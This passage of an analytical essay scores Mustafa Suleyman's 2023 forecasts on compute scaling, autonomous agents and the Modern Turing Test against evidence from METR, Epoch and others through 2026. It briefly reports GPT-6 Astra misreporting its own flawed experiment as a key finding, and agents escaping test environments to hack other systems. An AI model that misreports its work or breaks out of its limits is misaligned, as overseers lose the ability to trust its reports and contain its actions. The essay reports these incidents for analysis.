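Suleyman's forecasts do much better on the most favourable, if unlikely, reading: that he meant effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms. At Epoch's rate of about threefold a year, those gains add up quickly, and Grok 4 came out 2.33 years after GPT-4:

3^2.33 ≈ 13, and 24 × 13 ≈ 310

On this measure, Grok 4 was roughly 300 times larger than GPT-4. Grok 3, released five months earlier, was about 180 times larger, so it would have met the 18-month forecast.

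The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improved. If they improved only twofold a year, Grok 4's multiple would be about 120; at fourfold it would be about 600. Using an industry average may also overstate xAI's own progress. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that the company "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", and Grok 4 was not clearly better than rivals trained on less compute.

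The three-year forecast would probably have come true as well. With threefold improvement each year for 3.3 years, a model finished in July 2026 would need about 26 times GPT-4's raw compute to count as 1,000 times larger. Astra probably had more than that. If the improvement were twofold each year, Astra would have needed about 100 times GPT-4's raw compute, which it may not have reached.

### Suleyman's 2026 forecast

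On 8 April 2026, five months before the three-year deadline, Suleyman forecast "something like another 1,000x in effective compute by the end of 2028" in an MIT Technology Review essay, *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (Suleyman, 2026). The essay does not mention the 2023 forecasts, but its figure of over 10^26 FLOP for the largest models is hard to reconcile with them, since 100 times GPT-4's compute would be over 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

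In the essay, Suleyman also dropped the old rule that compute grows tenfold a year. He said compute had grown a trillionfold since 2010, which works out to about 6.3 times a year up to 2025, and cited Epoch's rate of 5 times a year since 2020.

A thousandfold increase in effective compute between April 2026 and the end of 2028 requires growth of about 12.6 times a year, faster than the tenfold annual growth his 2023 forecast required. But if effective compute includes better algorithms, they can supply much of that growth. If they multiply effective compute by 3 each year, they would contribute a factor of about 20, and raw compute would need to grow 50-fold, or about 4.2 times a year. That is slightly below the existing trend, while the 2023 forecast required double the trend rate. A 50-fold increase from Grok 4 would mean a training run with about 1,200 times GPT-4's compute, close to what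 he told The Economist to expect by September 2028.

Suleyman may not have been counting algorithms this way. The essay lists them among the trends behind the forecast, just before "Put all this together". But a longer version published the same day, *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (Suleyman, 2026), defines effective compute as "the actual number of calculations your computer can run" during training. That definition includes gains from chips spending less time idle, but not gains from better algorithms. Taken literally, it would make the new forecast harder to meet than the old one, since raw compute growing fivefold a year would rise only about 80-fold by the end of 2028. Neither version specifies whether the thousandfold increase applies to a single training run or to the industry's total capacity.

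## What the extra compute was expected to make possible, and what models can do

Suleyman expected larger models to take actions as well as produce text. In the film for The Economist, he argued that each tenfold increase in compute tends to bring new capabilities. He predicted that the next ones would be planning "over multiple time horizons" and generating a sequence of actions, whereas GPT-4 produced text in one go. He concluded that by 2028 an AI would quite likely be able to do most of the work of launching a product by itself, including phoning people to negotiate. He called such a system artificial capable intelligence, or ACI, and placed it between the chatbots of 2023 and the still speculative artificial general intelligence.

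Later in the conversation he said that such capabilities "don't just naturally emerge from the models" and that developers try to engineer them. Both statements can be true if compute makes a capability possible and engineers then develop it. But then no one can predict from compute alone when models will have that capability.

### The Modern Turing Test

Suleyman also proposed a way to recognise ACI. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges messages with an unseen partner and guesses whether it is a machine. Chatbots could nearly pass it by 2023, and Suleyman thought passing did not show whether a system could plan, according to Fortune (2023). He described a replacement, the Modern Turing Test, in a July essay, *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023). An AI gets $100,000 and has a few months to turn it into $1 million on a retail web platform. It would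 have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing.

Suleyman gave two timetables. In the essay, the AI would do all the work while a person approved some steps, opened a bank account and signed the contracts. He wrote that this "could be as little as two years away", which meant July 2025. When Rob Wiblin raised the two-year figure on 80,000 Hours, Suleyman stressed that he had called it plausible "with minor human oversight". He gave The Economist a timetable of five years, to September 2028, and expected the AI to do only "the majority of that task" autonomously by then.

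Suleyman also wrote that models in 2023 still lacked reliable memory and a way to break a goal into smaller goals and pursue them in order. He thought developers should probably pause before releasing such a system into the real economy.

The profit target makes the test hard to interpret. As Wiblin pointed out, reaching it would take superhuman performance, at least at making a profit. An AI could do every step competently and still lose money because nobody wanted the product. The share of the work that an AI can do alone is a fairer test of the forecast than whether it makes a million dollars.

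### Long tasks

The best-known measure of whether models can plan and act over time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that this measures how hard the work is, not how long the model spends on it. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

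GPT-5 came out a month after Suleyman's first deadline, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Suleyman was right that models would learn to carry out long sequences of actions, and this happened well before 2028. The two-year timetable for his test looks too short, since a model that fails half of its two-hour software tasks is far from able to run a business for months.

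His five-year timetable looks better. Three months of full-time work is about 520 hours, or 13 times a 40-hour week. Faisal reports that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would reach 520 hours in about 13 months, or late 2027. But this projection covers only software tasks with clear success criteria, and models would succeed at tasks of that length only 50 per cent of the time.

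The horizons are uncertain. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon might really be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

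Models do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR added such tasks in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

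Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found an even larger gap by comparing horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which is an extrapolation, so the projection may account for some of the gap.

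### Paid work and running a business

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tried something close to the Modern Turing Test in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he describes telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, produced the first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan. Then it asked to start sending records requests to local governments.

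Mollick stopped it there because he worried that it would take customers' money and fail to deliver. The business neither made nor lost money, so the trial is little evidence of whether Fable could have run it. The model's estimate of its chance of success was 20 to 40 per cent. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan, and he thought a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt. Such an attempt would be close to the version of the test that Suleyman had called plausible by 2025, although Mollick's target was far lower than $1 million.

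The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on a broader range of the work a business needs, using paid freelance projects in fields such as graphic design, architecture, video and web development. Human judges compare each result with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the earlier Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects and fell short on the rest, while the best agent when the index launched had succeeded on 2.5 per cent.

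Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. Graders marked each result against the requirements an employee would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their results if a person had submitted them. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models.

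A second round in November tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent of the requirements and Fable 5.2 met 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at first attempts and choose their own output over better human work. An unsupervised AI running a business would have no one to catch such mistakes. Still, 82 per cent of an employee's requirements is a lot of work, and Suleyman told The Economist to expect only "the majority".

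### Reliable action

In June 2024, Suleyman, by then at Microsoft, estimated that models could act with 80 per cent accuracy and said users would need 99 per cent to trust them, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed*. He expected reaching 99 per cent to take two more model generations, up to 100 times more compute and perhaps two years.

The last 19 points matter because errors accumulate. If every step has the same chance of success and the model can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing a ten-step task is:

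0.80^10 ≈ 11 per cent, or 0.99^10 ≈ 90 per cent

The two-year period in Suleyman's forecast ended in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out three months later with perhaps 70 times GPT-4's compute, so he was close on both the date and the amount of compute.

The accuracy is harder to check, because METR does not publish horizons at 99 per cent reliability. But if a week-long software task takes at least 100 steps, a model that finishes it half the time must get more than 99 per cent of the steps right, or notice and fix many of its mistakes. Either would meet the intent of Suleyman's estimate for well-specified software work. Results from Epoch and Naam suggest that models still fall well short of it in other kinds of work.

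### The dangers he expected

Suleyman used the same scale for his warnings. He feared that people could gain state-like power by using models two to four orders of magnitude larger to persuade others, operate software and direct other AIs. Astra is probably just below that range. Mollick's experiment suggests that one person can now get some of the output of a small company, but it is not evidence of state-like power, and most of the range is still untested.

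Wiblin asked how Suleyman could call for "buying time" in his book while building one of the world's largest supercomputers. Suleyman replied that the spread of powerful models to everyone threatened states more than the models' existence did. He said commercial and geopolitical incentives were so strong that others would build such models whether or not Inflection took part. By taking part, the company could help shape the rules, as it had when it signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

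Later events support part of this answer, since the industry scaled up without Inflection. But any developer, including those Wiblin was worried about, can use the same argument to justify going ahead.

Suleyman was not worried about the hundredfold training run itself. He put the threat from autonomous or self-improving models on "a decade timeframe", meaning the medium term rather than exactly ten years. He said it could come sooner if developers designed models to set their own goals or retrain themselves. He also expected scale to help with safety, because developers had found it easier to align larger models, or make them behave as intended.

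Some of this now looks too relaxed, because AI agents were already breaking out of their developers' limits three years into the decade Suleyman was discussing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. METR has investigated how agents behaved in one hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents don't refute Suleyman's claim about training runs, because they happened in testing, and they were far from existential threats.

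AI has also begun to speed up its own development. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up too.

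A small METR experiment gives some public evidence that newer models speed up research. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, and METR's staff found the models' own ideas for evaluations useless, so research as a whole has probably sped up by less.

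On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold its own safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. Either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet that threshold. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. The announcement is partly a forecast, from a company that was about to sell shares. Suleyman feared models that rewrite their own code and retrain themselves, and the announcement falls short of that because people still direct the research. Even so, a leading developer now expects AI to accelerate its progress substantially, much earlier than Suleyman's timeframe of a decade would suggest.

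### Whether compute per run was the right predictor

Suleyman linked planning and action to models trained with over 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, but models gained these abilities with much less. GPT-5, which probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, could handle two-hour tasks.

METR's original data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or growing 3.3-fold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year. Compute for the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, so something other than that compute must have sped up.

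Part of the change could come from METR's scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. But the gains since GPT-5 are all above 30 minutes, where Fithian found a much steadier relationship between task length and difficulty.

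Reinforcement learning explains much of the rest. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and models have improved most in those areas. Developers also let models reason for longer before answering and gave them better software for using tools, neither of which adds to training compute.

A defender of Suleyman could reply that he never said a capability needed a thousandfold increase in compute, only that the capability and the increase would both arrive within five years. In his July 2023 essay, he even named combining reinforcement learning with language models as a promising route. Reinforcement learning also uses training compute, and it has to start from a capable model, because a model that never succeeds at a task has no successes to learn from. If better algorithms count toward the increase, the models of 2025 are much closer to a thousandfold.

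These are good reasons to think compute mattered, but weaker reasons to rely on compute per training run, which was little help in predicting when agents would arrive. A developer's total compute would probably have been a better guide, since it also covers experiments and longer reasoning, and OpenAI's total grew much faster than the compute used in its largest known runs. By June 2024, Suleyman himself had moved away from emphasising size. The Decoder reports that he said the quality of training data was becoming critical and pointed to Phi-3, a small Microsoft model that matched or beat GPT-3.5.

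### How other forecasters did

Most forecasters have recently expected too little from AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed that by July. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

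Company leaders were the exception and were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. Todd did not score Suleyman's 2023 statements, but the rule fits Suleyman's compute forecasts fairly well. Suleyman expected a model trained on 100 times GPT-4's compute in 18 months, and Astra had probably not quite reached that level after three years.

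On self-improvement, Suleyman's error was more like that of the experts, who underestimated how much progress there would be and how soon it would come. Even Ajeya Cotra, who now measures AI at METR, recently made that mistake. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By November it was about a working week.
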